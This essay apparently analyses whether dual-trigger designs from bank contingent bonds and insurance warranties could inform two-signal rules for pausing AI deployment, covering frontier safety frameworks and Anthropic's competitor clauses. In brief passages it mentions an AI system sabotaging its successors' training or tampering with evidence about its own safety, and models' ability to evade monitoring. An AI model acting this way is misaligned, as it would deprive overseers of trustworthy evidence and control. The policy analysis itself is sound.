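# Dual-trigger contingent instruments and two-signal triggers for AI deployment pauses

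## What a trigger is, in bank bonds and in AI safety policies

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that sets off a specified action once it is met. Some bank bonds have triggers that convert them into shares if the bank's finances weaken past a set point, which reduces the bank's debt. Companies that build advanced AI include similar triggers in their safety policies. For example, if a model becomes able to help people make biological weapons, the policy calls for stronger safeguards, and some versions also call for holding the model back until those safeguards are ready.

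A dual trigger fires only when two conditions hold at the same time. After the 2008 financial crisis, *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger* (McDonald, 2011) proposed a bank bond that turns into shares only when the bank's share price and an index of financial firms have both fallen below set levels. A similar rule could in principle require an AI developer to halt or slow the deployment of its models only when a measure of that developer and a measure of the whole AI industry had both crossed a threshold. Whether this would work better than a rule with one measure is an open question, and the case for it rests on an analogy with finance.

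### Debt, equity and the bond that converts

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with debt and partly with equity. Debt is borrowed money, including customers' deposits, and the bank owes a fixed sum whatever happens. Equity is the owners' money, the value left after subtracting the debts, so losses reduce it first. A bank whose equity reaches zero can no longer cover what it owes. Well before then, depositors withdraw their money, trading partners become reluctant to deal with the bank, and it may have to sell assets at steep discounts, which causes further losses.

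Fresh equity would help, but it is hardest to raise when a bank is in trouble. *Strengthening the going-concern role of AT1* (Coelho, Lengwiler and colleagues, 2026) explains why existing shareholders are reluctant to provide it. They would bear the full cost of the new capital, while much of the benefit would go to the bank's creditors, whose loans would become safer. So shareholders wait, even when acting early would make the bank as a whole worth more. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse raised roughly 4 billion francs in October 2022, it relied heavily on existing shareholders and sold the shares 32% below the market price.

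A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, behaves like an ordinary bond until an event named in its contract occurs. Then the bond turns into shares or, in some versions, the bank writes it down, cancelling some or all of the debt.

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes 94, including 4 in contingent bonds, so its equity is 6. The bonds convert into shares if equity falls below 5.125% of assets. The bank then loses 4 on bad loans, which cuts its assets to 96 and its equity to 2, or about 2% of assets. This triggers the conversion, which reduces the bank's debt to 90 and returns its equity to 6. The conversion brings in no new money and assets stay at 96, but the bank has restored its equity without having to find a buyer for new shares. The former bondholders now own part of the bank alongside the old shareholders.

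The 5.125% in the example is the minimum that international banking rules set for these bonds, and many countries require 7%. The example counts all assets in full, but the real rules weight them by riskiness. A trigger tied to a number like this is mechanical. *CoCo issuance and bank fragility* (2017), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, contrasts it with a discretionary trigger, which depends on a supervisor's judgment. The bonds that Coelho and colleagues examine have both kinds of trigger.

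A bank's trouble is idiosyncratic when it is limited to that bank, for example because the bank lent too much to one property company that then collapsed. Systematic trouble affects the whole industry, as in 2008. Both kinds lower the bank's share price, but an index of many financial firms should fall sharply only when the trouble is systematic, which is why McDonald's bond includes an index.

### Thresholds in AI safety frameworks

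Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train models at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. Several publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have followed, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea.

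A capability threshold is the level at which a named capability starts to matter, and it works as a trigger. Anthropic (2026) calls the principle an "if-then" commitment. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), controls on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic activated safeguards of this class in May 2025.

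Earlier versions of the policy went further, committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This was close to a single-signal trigger based on the capability of Anthropic's own models, although a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

These thresholds are much less precise than the ones in bond contracts. A bank's capital ratio is a number, and everyone can see whether it is above or below 5.125%. Anthropic reports that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it was unsure whether they had passed them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, yet the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory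 trial. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

The action is often as vague as the signal. A review of these policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), faults one framework for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would make a pause necessary, and gives it 25% on that criterion. Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, and promises delays only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. Anyone who wants to add a second signal to an AI pause trigger therefore has to begin by specifying a first signal and a definite pause for it to set off, since existing frameworks provide little of either.

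### Deployment, training and access

People use "pause" for several actions. Pausing deployment means halting or slowing the release of a model to users. Delaying training means creating the next model later. Restricting access means keeping a model in service for fewer people or fewer uses, for instance by reserving its riskier abilities for vetted customers.

Anthropic did more than one of these in the autumn of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused model launches and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay saying the delay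 was meant to give the company time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and improve its alignment. No incident prompted that delay, but Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said a security breach had forced his company to pause its own model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

The distinction matters because each act guards against different harms. A deployment pause keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it, but does not restrict its use inside the company that built it. One of the main concerns in Anthropic's policy is that an AI system its developers rely on heavily could sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Amodei's further step of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research addresses internal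 use, and a deployment trigger would not cover it. From here on, "pause" without further qualification means a halt or slowing of deployment.

### How a trigger goes wrong

A false pause, which is a type I error or false positive, occurs when a trigger fires but the danger it guards against is absent. A missed pause, a type II error, occurs when the danger is present but the trigger doesn't fire. McDonald uses the same terms for bonds that convert when the bank doesn't need capital and bonds that fail to convert when it does.

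A trigger can also fire correctly but too late to help. Shortly before Credit Suisse raised capital in October 2022, for example, it reported a capital ratio of 12.6%, far above the level at which its contingent bonds would have absorbed losses. The mechanical trigger never fired. The bank kept paying interest on the bonds until March 2023, when they absorbed losses only because the Swiss supervisor had declared a viability event. The AI counterpart is a late pause, which comes some time after the danger has arisen. If anyone can use the model, even a short delay could do serious harm.

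All of these can happen when everyone acts honestly. Gaming means moving a measure, without changing the danger it stands for, to fire or block a trigger. Developers have discussed pretraining loss as a measure for pacing AI. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that does not use the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and look weaker than it was.

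### The claim and what it rests on

The claim under test is that a trigger requiring both a developer signal and an industry index would cause fewer false pauses, and less gaming, than a trigger with one measure. Part of this follows from logic alone. If a rule pauses a developer when its own signal crosses a threshold, adding a second condition can remove pauses but never add them. The new rule therefore cannot cause more false pauses than the old one, but it cannot cause more correct ones either. Its benefit depends on which pauses the second condition removes.

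A search found no published proposal to apply a dual trigger of this kind to AI pauses, and no trial of one, but it was too brief to rule either out. There are related proposals. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, then proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone.

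Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the idea but objecting that pretraining loss misses whatever a model learns in later training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures has therefore already been proposed, but the measures in this exchange mostly describe a developer's own models, and using several of them is different from requiring an industry index to cross its own threshold before anyone pauses.

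With no tested design to examine, the case for the transfer has to rest on its premises. It needs four:

1. The two signals err for separate reasons.
2. Real danger shows in both signals.
3. A missed pause is not vastly costlier than a false one.
4. Those who would game the trigger want to fire it, not block it.

A second signal is worth having only if its errors are separate from those of the first. If a developer's test gives a false alarm and the industry index draws on other evidence, the index will probably not meet its condition, which prevents a needless pause. The second condition gives no protection against a common shock, a single event or measurement fault that moves both signals at once, such as a flaw in a benchmark that feeds both.

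The premise that real danger shows in both signals looks doubtful. McDonald's bond is designed to let a bank fail if it gets into trouble alone while the rest of the industry is doing well. Likewise, the two-signal rule would prevent a pause if only one AI developer's model had become dangerous. The premise is more likely to hold for dangers that arise across the industry at about the same time, for instance because rival models reach similar capabilities within months of each other.

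McDonald judges a missed conversion much more serious than a false one, because a healthy bank that has converted needlessly can buy the new shares back. This reasoning is awkward to apply to AI because a false pause is harder to undo. Fortune describes companies worried about losing customers to a competitor's more capable product. That difficulty counts in favor of the dual trigger, but a missed pause could allow severe harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

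Whether a dual trigger is hard to game depends on who gains from a pause. Someone who wants to fire it has to move both measures, and an industry-wide measure should be hard for a single party to shift, but someone who wants to block it only has to hold back one. In banking, a trader who owns the bonds may profit by pushing the share price down until they convert. A rival might likewise want an AI developer to be forced to stop. But the developer itself would usually lose from a pause, and it runs many of the tests. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the prospect of very costly safeguards or a pause had given the company an incentive not to declare that its models had crossed a threshold.

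## How dual-trigger bonds and insurance contracts work

In McDonald's example of a dual trigger, a bank sells a five-year bond for $1,000 when its share price is $100 and an index of financial firms is at 100. The bond turns into shares once the share price is below $50 and the index is below 90 at the same time. Conversion therefore requires a much larger fall in the bank's share price than in the index.

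On conversion, the bondholder receives 20 shares, which is $1,000 divided by the trigger price of $50. The contract fixes the number of shares on the day of issue. Share prices often jump past a threshold, so the price on the day of conversion might be $48, which would make the 20 shares worth $960. The bank no longer owes the $1,000, even if the shares are worth less than that.

Here are the four possible combinations, with illustrative prices:

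| Share price | Index | Conditions that hold | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 95 | Neither | The bank pays interest and repays $1,000 after five years |
| $70 | 80 | Index only | The same: a sound bank keeps its debt through an industry slump |
| $45 | 95 | Share price only | No conversion: the bank still owes $1,000 and may go bankrupt |
| $45 | 80 | Both | The bond becomes 20 shares, worth $900 |

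Suppose the bank loses heavily to a fraud that affected no other bank. Its share price falls to $45 and then to $10, while the index stays at 95. The bond remains debt throughout. If the bank defaults, the bondholders rank behind depositors and ordinary creditors and recover whatever is left, like the holders of any other subordinated debt.

Both conditions must hold at the same time, but one may be met long before the other. In one of McDonald's examples, the share price falls to its trigger of $50 while the index is at 150, so the bond does not convert. The index reaches its trigger of 90 only after the share price has fallen to $20. The bond then converts into 20 shares worth only $400 in total. The bank still owed the whole debt while its share price fell from $50 to $20, which is when it most needed relief.

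The conversion depends only on market prices, with no role for regulators or accountants. McDonald wanted this because accounting figures had been a poor guide in the 2008 crisis. The five largest US financial institutions that failed or needed rescue had all reported, in the quarter before, more capital than the rules required. Accounting rules can also change under political pressure, as in early 2009, when the US body that sets them relaxed its requirements for valuing assets at market prices.

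### Why the index condition is there

McDonald wanted badly run banks to be able to go bankrupt in good times because that possibility gives managers a reason to be careful. Managers would have less to fear if a bank's debt turned into shares whenever the bank lost enough money. But letting a bank fail is much more dangerous in a crisis. Murphy, Walsh and Willison explain in a Bank of England paper, *Precautionary contingent capital* (2012), that one failure is more likely to spread to other banks when the whole system is weak. When the system is strong, the bonds can safely remain debt and keep up the pressure on managers.

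When the share price is $45 and the index is 95, the bond stays as debt even though the bank may well be failing. The design does not assume that the share price is wrong, and McDonald did not add the index to catch cases where the market has misjudged a bank. McDonald also thinks a needless conversion does fairly little harm, so there was little reason to add a second condition just to prevent one.

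McDonald's index can block the trigger even when the first signal is right, because the aim is to withhold help from a bank whose failure the system can absorb. This differs from a second signal meant to filter out errors, which should block the trigger only when the first signal is wrong.

The index threshold determines how often the index blocks conversion. With a high enough threshold, the second condition would almost always hold, and the bond would in effect respond only to the bank's own share price. The contract can therefore protect a bank at all times or only in a crisis, depending on the threshold, which McDonald treats as a policy choice.

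### A declared crisis or a single market price

McDonald's first draft dates from December 2009. The Squam Lake Working Group, made up of fifteen academics, had proposed another dual trigger that April in *An Expedited Resolution Mechanism for Distressed Financial Firms*. Their bond would convert only if regulators had declared a systemic crisis and the bank had also broken a covenant (a promise in the bond contract), such as one to keep its capital above a certain share of its risk-weighted assets.

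The group wanted to limit conversion to a crisis in order to preserve the discipline that debt imposes at other times, which was also McDonald's reason. The group included the covenant because, without it, sound banks would have to convert along with weak ones and would have less reason to stay sound. Regulators would also face enormous political pressure over a declaration that converted every bank's bonds at once. The group considered replacing the declaration with an objective measure of the financial system, but thought that would cause more problems because the data would probably be imprecise, late and open to later revision.

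McDonald's index avoids some of those problems, since share prices are available every day and nobody revises them. It also removes the need for regulators to declare a crisis, which they might put off until too late for fear of damaging confidence. McDonald wonders whether declaring a crisis could cause one or make it worse.

The economist Mark Flannery, whose earlier work inspired both proposals, used only one condition. His "contingent capital certificates" would convert into shares when the market value of a bank's equity fell too low relative to its assets. As American Banker's *Viewpoint* describes it, a $1,000 bond would become $1,000 worth of shares at the current price, so its holder would get 50 shares at $20 each or 100 at $10. Only enough bonds would convert to bring the bank's capital back to its target.

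Flannery's bond has no industry condition, so it would help a bank that got into trouble alone. He designed it this way to deal with banks so large that governments feel obliged to rescue them, a problem McDonald deliberately left to other policies. The choice between one trigger and two therefore depends partly on whether the system can tolerate a single bank's failure. It usually can if the bank is small, but a very large bank's failure may threaten the rest of the system even when the industry index has not fallen much.

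### What the second condition does to the bond's price

Investors want extra interest for holding a bond that might convert on bad terms. McDonald estimated how much by simulating 50,000 five-year paths for the share price and the index. He based the size of the price swings on US bank shares and a financial index between 1992 and 2007, and assumed a correlation of about 0.8 between the two and a risk-free interest rate of 4%.

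A bond that always converted at exactly $50 would need no extra interest. Its holder would end up with either $1,000 in cash or $1,000 in shares, so it would pay the riskless 4%. Anything above that is the yield premium. With the share trigger at $50, the premium varies with the index trigger as follows:

| Index trigger | Yield premium per year | Extra interest on $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.23% | $2.30 |
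| 70 | 0.38% | $3.80 |
| 60 | 0.54% | $5.40 |
| 50 | 0.48% | $4.80 |
| 40 | 0.25% | $2.50 |

The premium arises because the share price may fall further before the index reaches its trigger. A rough calculation from McDonald's inputs suggests that the index is around 70 when the share price has halved. By then the index has usually fallen below a trigger of 80, so the bond converts near $50 and the holder loses little. With a trigger of 60, the index usually has further to fall. If it reaches 60, the share price may be far below $50, making the 20 shares worth much less than $1,000.

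With a trigger of 40, a conversion would probably be costlier still, but the index hardly ever falls that far. The bond nearly always remains debt, and the bank in this simulation never goes bankrupt, so it repays in full. The premium is therefore almost the same at 40 as at 80. An investor could not tell from the yield alone whether the second condition makes little difference, as at 80, or blocks almost every conversion, as at 40.

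The table does not cover the index trigger of 90 used in the worked example. By the same rough calculation, the index would usually be below 90 by the time the share price halved. The index condition would therefore block conversion mostly for banks whose problems were specific to them, as McDonald intended.

Pennacchi (2010), in *A Structural Model of Contingent Bank Capital*, simulated a bank that, like real banks, could go bankrupt and suffer sudden losses. The paper compared the interest that investors would require on three kinds of bond. The first converted when shareholders' equity had shrunk to 2% of deposits. The second converted only if a financial index had also fallen by at least 10%. The third was ordinary subordinated debt, which never converts.

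Investors required more interest on the dual-trigger bond than on the single-trigger bond, but less than on subordinated debt. A single-trigger bond normally converts while the bank still has some capital left, so its holders usually get their full $1,000 in shares. They lose money only if a sudden loss wipes out the remaining capital. The single-trigger bond was therefore fairly safe, and it paid 4.39% if the bank started with plenty of capital and 5.41% if it started close to the trigger, compared with 4.23% on a government bond. The dual-trigger bond's index condition removes this protection whenever the industry is doing well. The bond then behaves like subordinated debt, and its holders' repayment depends on whether the bank survives.

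The effect reversed for bonds whose holders lost money on conversion. Pennacchi also tested bonds that gave holders at most $900 in shares for each $1,000 lent, and adding the index condition lowered their yield because it made conversion less likely. A second condition may therefore help or hurt holders, depending on what they receive at conversion.

Pennacchi also found that safer bonds tend to give shareholders better incentives, which complicates the argument by Squam Lake and McDonald that debt should remain debt in normal times so that managers fear bankruptcy. When bondholders are well protected, shareholders gain less from taking big risks at bondholders' expense and have less reason to put off raising new equity. These tests did not include the dual-trigger bond, but it would probably provide less of this benefit because it is riskier than the single-trigger version with full conversion.

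McDonald concluded that contingent bonds in general seemed "problematic" and that there was no persuasive evidence for using them instead of making banks issue more shares. One argument in their favor was that they might be a political compromise between regulators who wanted more capital and bankers who did not.

### The triggers that banks chose

Banks did start issuing contingent bonds, but with different triggers. Murphy and colleagues describe the early ones. In November 2009 the British bank Lloyds exchanged some of its existing debt for bonds that would convert into shares if its core capital fell below 5% of risk-weighted assets. In March 2010 the Dutch bank Rabobank issued €1.25 billion of notes with a 7% trigger. If the trigger was met, Rabobank would buy the notes back at a quarter of their face value instead of converting them. Credit Suisse's 2011 bonds also had a 7% trigger,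 but the Swiss regulator could also order conversion.

That combination of a capital ratio and a regulator's judgment became common. According to VoxEU's *The real consequences of CoCo issuance*, banks issued $521 billion of contingent bonds in 731 issues between 2009 and 2015. By value, 56% had both a mechanical and a discretionary trigger, and the other 44% had only a discretionary one.

Many issued bonds therefore have two triggers, but breaching either one is enough for conversion, as a primer on Hedge Fund Alpha explains. McDonald's design requires both to be breached, so adding the second trigger reduces the occasions for conversion. Both triggers in the issued bonds concern the individual bank, so neither serves as an industry index.

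Kyle's *How to Implement Contingent Capital* recommends the either-or arrangement, in which one trigger is enough to force conversion, because regulators and markets fail in different ways. If regulators give a weak bank too much time, a low share price can still force conversion. If investors keep the share price up because they expect a government rescue, a failed regulatory test can force it instead. Requiring both triggers would prevent conversion in both cases.

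No bank appears to have issued a bond with McDonald's dual price trigger. Even a single market trigger found little support. An early Moody's list of contingent bonds has question marks in place of an issue date for Flannery's design. Euromoney's *Contingent convertibles* reports that banks responded coolly when Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England called for market-based triggers. GlobalCapital's *Market value triggers for bank Cocos are still a bad idea* complained that academics kept proposing these triggers although nobody close to the market had asked for them.

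This resistance is not evidence that market prices give worse warnings. Murphy and colleagues found that the market values of the 50 largest banks fell relative to their regulatory capital from 2007 onwards. They also cite a study by Claessens, Herring and Schoenmaker of a trigger that fires when a bank loses 40% of its market value within about three months. Of six major US institutions that failed or nearly failed, three would have tripped it in December 2007, two in March 2008 and the last in June 2008. Lehman Brothers would have tripped it six months before its collapse.

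The study is good evidence that a price trigger can fire early, but weaker evidence that such a trigger is accurate, because all six institutions got into severe trouble. Measuring how often the trigger would fire needlessly would also require counting the sound banks whose shares fell 40% in the same period.

### What happened at Credit Suisse

The failure of Credit Suisse in March 2023 severely tested the triggers that banks had chosen. Customers were withdrawing their money, but the mechanical trigger had still not been met when the Swiss supervisor ordered the bank to cancel about 16 billion francs of contingent bonds as part of an emergency takeover by UBS. The bondholders got nothing, but the shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

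Normally shareholders lose everything before bondholders lose anything. These bonds could reverse that order because their terms required them to be written down, not converted into shares. Allen, Golfari and Won (2023), in *CoCo-Induced Collapse and Bank Equity Returns*, argue that such terms give shareholders a valuable option, since a collapse can cancel debt without diluting their ownership. They studied banks in 28 countries that had issued contingent bonds. When a bank that already had a large amount of these bonds announced new ones that would favor shareholders, its share price tended to show an unusual rise. They believe the option "apparently was exercised" at Credit Suisse.

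In October 2025 a Swiss federal court ruled that the write-down had no legal basis, partly because the bank had still met its capital requirements. The supervisor said it would appeal. A supervisor can use a discretionary trigger when a ratio-based one fails to activate, but investors may then spend years disputing whether its conditions were met.

McDonald's bond would probably have done no better. Credit Suisse's shares lost more than 80% of their value between early 2021 and mid-March 2023. A bond issued in early 2021 with a single trigger at half the share price would have converted by the summer of 2022, months before the worst withdrawals. But European bank shares overall were higher in March 2023 than in early 2021, despite a sharp fall that month. A dual trigger that also depended on an index of those shares would therefore have left the bond as debt.

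The Swiss government feared that a disorderly failure of Credit Suisse would damage the wider financial system, so it backed the takeover with public money and guarantees. Under the logic of the dual trigger, however, the bank was in trouble largely by itself and the authorities could let it fail. Credit Suisse was large enough for its own trouble to endanger the financial system before the index reflected that danger. McDonald's design leaves this case to other policies, which is a serious limitation for any industry with only a few very large firms.

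### Industry loss warranties and basis risk

Although the dual price trigger never caught on in banking, insurers have long used a similar rule. An insurer that covers homes against hurricanes usually buys protection from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Ordinary reinsurance pays according to the insurer's own losses, but an industry loss warranty pays only if a disaster costs the insurance industry more than a stated amount, such as $40 billion. An outside organization, such as Property Claim Services in the United States, provides the industry figure.

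Some of these contracts depend on the industry figure alone. Others also require the insurer to have suffered a loss of its own, which makes them dual triggers. The threshold for the insurer's own loss is often so low that any serious storm would pass it, so the industry condition usually decides whether the contract pays. The insurer's condition is there mainly to show that the buyer is covering a real loss, so that the contract can count as reinsurance rather than a bet on the weather. In McDonald's example, by contrast, the condition for the bank is demanding and the one for the industry is mild.

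Suppose an insurer buys $20 million of cover. The contract pays if a hurricane costs the industry more than $40 billion and costs the insurer more than $1 million. It pays the insurer's actual loss, up to the $20 million limit. Three storms would have quite different results:

| Industry loss | Insurer's own loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | $50 million | $20 million |
| $45 billion | $4 million | $4 million |
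| $25 billion | $60 million | Nothing |

The storm that costs the industry $25 billion causes this insurer's largest loss of the three, perhaps because it struck a city where the company had sold many policies. Yet the insurer receives nothing, because the industry's total loss was too small to trigger a payment. This is basis risk, the risk that a contract's payment will not match the loss it is supposed to cover, because the payment depends on some other measure.

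Basis risk can lead to overpayment or underpayment. A contract based on the industry figure alone, with a fixed payment of $20 million, would overpay an insurer that had lost only $4 million. Adding a condition on the insurer's own loss prevents such overpayments, but it doesn't help an insurer that loses $60 million in a disaster too small to meet the industry trigger, because an extra condition can only stop payments.

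Insurers accept this risk because the cover is often cheaper and simpler to arrange. The reinsurer does not have to examine every policy the insurer has sold, and a single insurer can do little to move an industry total. However, estimates of industry losses may take months to settle after a large disaster, so an insurer may know its own losses long before it knows whether the contract will pay out.

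McDonald's bond has the same gap, because a bank can collapse without getting any relief if the index is still high. McDonald wanted the gap, but an insurer that buys a warranty would rather not have it and accepts it in return for a lower price.

Choosing an index closer to the insurer's own business reduces basis risk. The contract could use losses in one state instead of the whole country, or give more weight to the areas where the insurer has most of its customers. The index is more likely to rise when the insurer suffers a large loss. But the insurer has more influence over a narrower index, and the second condition provides less independent information. If the index covered only the insurer's own policies, basis risk would disappear, but the contract would be ordinary reinsurance with a single trigger.

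## What the second condition is for

An insurer that buys an industry loss warranty accepts the industry condition to get a lower price. McDonald added an index so that a bank failing alone would get no relief. Someone writing a pause rule for AI might have another motive. The motive determines what the industry index should measure and whether a high reading should permit a pause or prevent one.

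### Three reasons to look at the rest of the industry

One purpose of the second condition is to check a noisy signal from the developer. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The tests may be wrong, but their result is more believable if rival models of similar strength show the same ability in tests that other people designed. The rule therefore pauses the company only if the rival models also show that ability.

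An index for this purpose has to cover models about as strong as the suspect one, since a weaker model's lack of the ability is little evidence that a stronger one lacks it too. If the company is ahead of everyone else, no comparable model exists, and the index stays low whether the alarm is true or false. A second laboratory could settle whether the alarm is true more directly by testing the suspect model itself, without an industry index.

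McDonald's own reason for the second condition was to act only when the danger is shared. If a pause trigger has the same purpose, its index should measure danger across the industry, counting both what the models can do and how well their developers guard them. Waiting for shared danger makes sense only if society can tolerate one dangerous developer, as it can usually tolerate one failed bank.

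AI companies tend to worry instead that a pause may be useless if rivals carry on. Suppose people send a developer's model 100,000 dangerous requests a month and its safeguards fail on 1% of them, so 1,000 succeed. The developer withdraws the model, and 80% of the requests move to a rival whose safeguards fail on 2%. Now 1,600 succeed, so the pause has increased misuse. If the rival's safeguards failed on only 0.5%, 400 would succeed, and with no comparable rival, none would. In general, a pause reduces this kind of misuse if the share of requests that move, multiplied by the rival's failure rate, is less than the developer's own failure rate.

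Here the index should measure what rivals would supply if the developer paused, and a high reading counts against pausing. Strong, careless rivals are therefore a reason to continue deployment, although they would trigger a pause under a shared-danger rule.

| Reason for the industry condition | What the index should measure | Reading that permits a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Check the developer signal | The same ability in similar models, using separate tests | High |
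| Act only on shared danger | Danger across the whole industry | High |
| Avoid a useless pause | The risk from rivals who would take the developer's place | Low |

The argument from uselessness works for misuse by customers, who can take their requests elsewhere. It is much weaker if the danger is that a developer might lose control of its own model, because a reckless rival adds a second danger without removing the first.

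### Anthropic's clauses about its competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains two commitments to delay development and deployment, and both depend on what competitors are doing.

They apply only when Anthropic has, or in one case is about to have, what it calls a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if AI normally improved ninefold in a year on some measure, it would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if AI tools are making it much faster than it would otherwise be.

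One commitment applies if Anthropic is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies if competitors have such a model, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. The table compares these commitments with a CoCo-style rule, which would pause Anthropic only when the whole industry was in the danger zone.

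| Once Anthropic has a highly capable model | Anthropic's commitment | A CoCo-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead has gone | No pause, because the index is low |
| Competitors have one or soon will, and all can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs | Probably no pause, because good safeguards keep the index low |
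| Competitors have one or soon will, and some cannot make such arguments | No commitment to delay | Pause, if enough of the industry is in danger |

The two approaches are almost opposites. Anthropic promises to delay when its rivals are behind or careful. A CoCo-style rule would pause Anthropic when they are advanced and careless, the one situation where it promises no delay. If the index measured capability but not safeguards, the rule would also pause Anthropic in the middle row. The leader's delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so it ends about when a CoCo-style pause would begin.

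Anthropic argues that a pause would be useless if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a further clause, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but does not necessarily commit to any delay.

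When careless rivals are close, a CoCo-style rule would require a pause, but Anthropic has a disclosure procedure instead. If it decides to proceed although industry-wide risk is high, partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of proceeding, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee it, must both approve.

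Other developers have used the same logic. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework stated more loosely that its measures might protect society only if other developers provided similar protection. Neither company treated rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason for more restraint.

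### How the default changed

The idea of letting a developer continue because its rivals are reckless is as old as these policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes Karnofsky's work on the concept in 2023 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite. METR's first post on the subject suggested that a developer might continue if others' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

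According to Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI, Anthropic's first exit clause, in 2023, applied only in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened it to cover any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also requires that the rival's actions pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because the extra risk from its models would be small, but it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

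On paper, Anthropic's old and new policies are closer than the argument about them suggests. If Anthropic knew everything about its rivals, it would stop under either policy unless there was a reckless rival. Under the old policy, it would pause if it lacked the required safeguards, unless a reckless rival was level with it or about to be. Under the new one, it would delay a highly capable model if no rival had one or if all the rivals that did were careful.

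If Anthropic was unsure about its rivals, the old policy kept the pause in force. Under the new policy Anthropic may proceed in that case, because its commitment to delay begins only with clear or strong evidence. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that the company might lower to weaker ones that it might raise. The new delays also begin at a much higher level of capability, whereas the old pause could apply to a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

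Doubt about competitors is likely to be common. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard to know how well they are managing their risks, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He also describes the competitor clauses as mainly a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside. A trustworthy industry index would give the clauses more force, because it could supply the evidence about rivals that Anthropic lacks. But if the index showed a high level of danger, it would release Anthropic from a delay.

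Williams and Freund worry that dropping the old commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while pausing would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. They argue that a published report admitting high risk while defending deployment will not cause the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

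Their final view is more favorable than that list suggests. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise the company would not keep. But they also conclude that if no company can safely stop alone, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that would stop them all.

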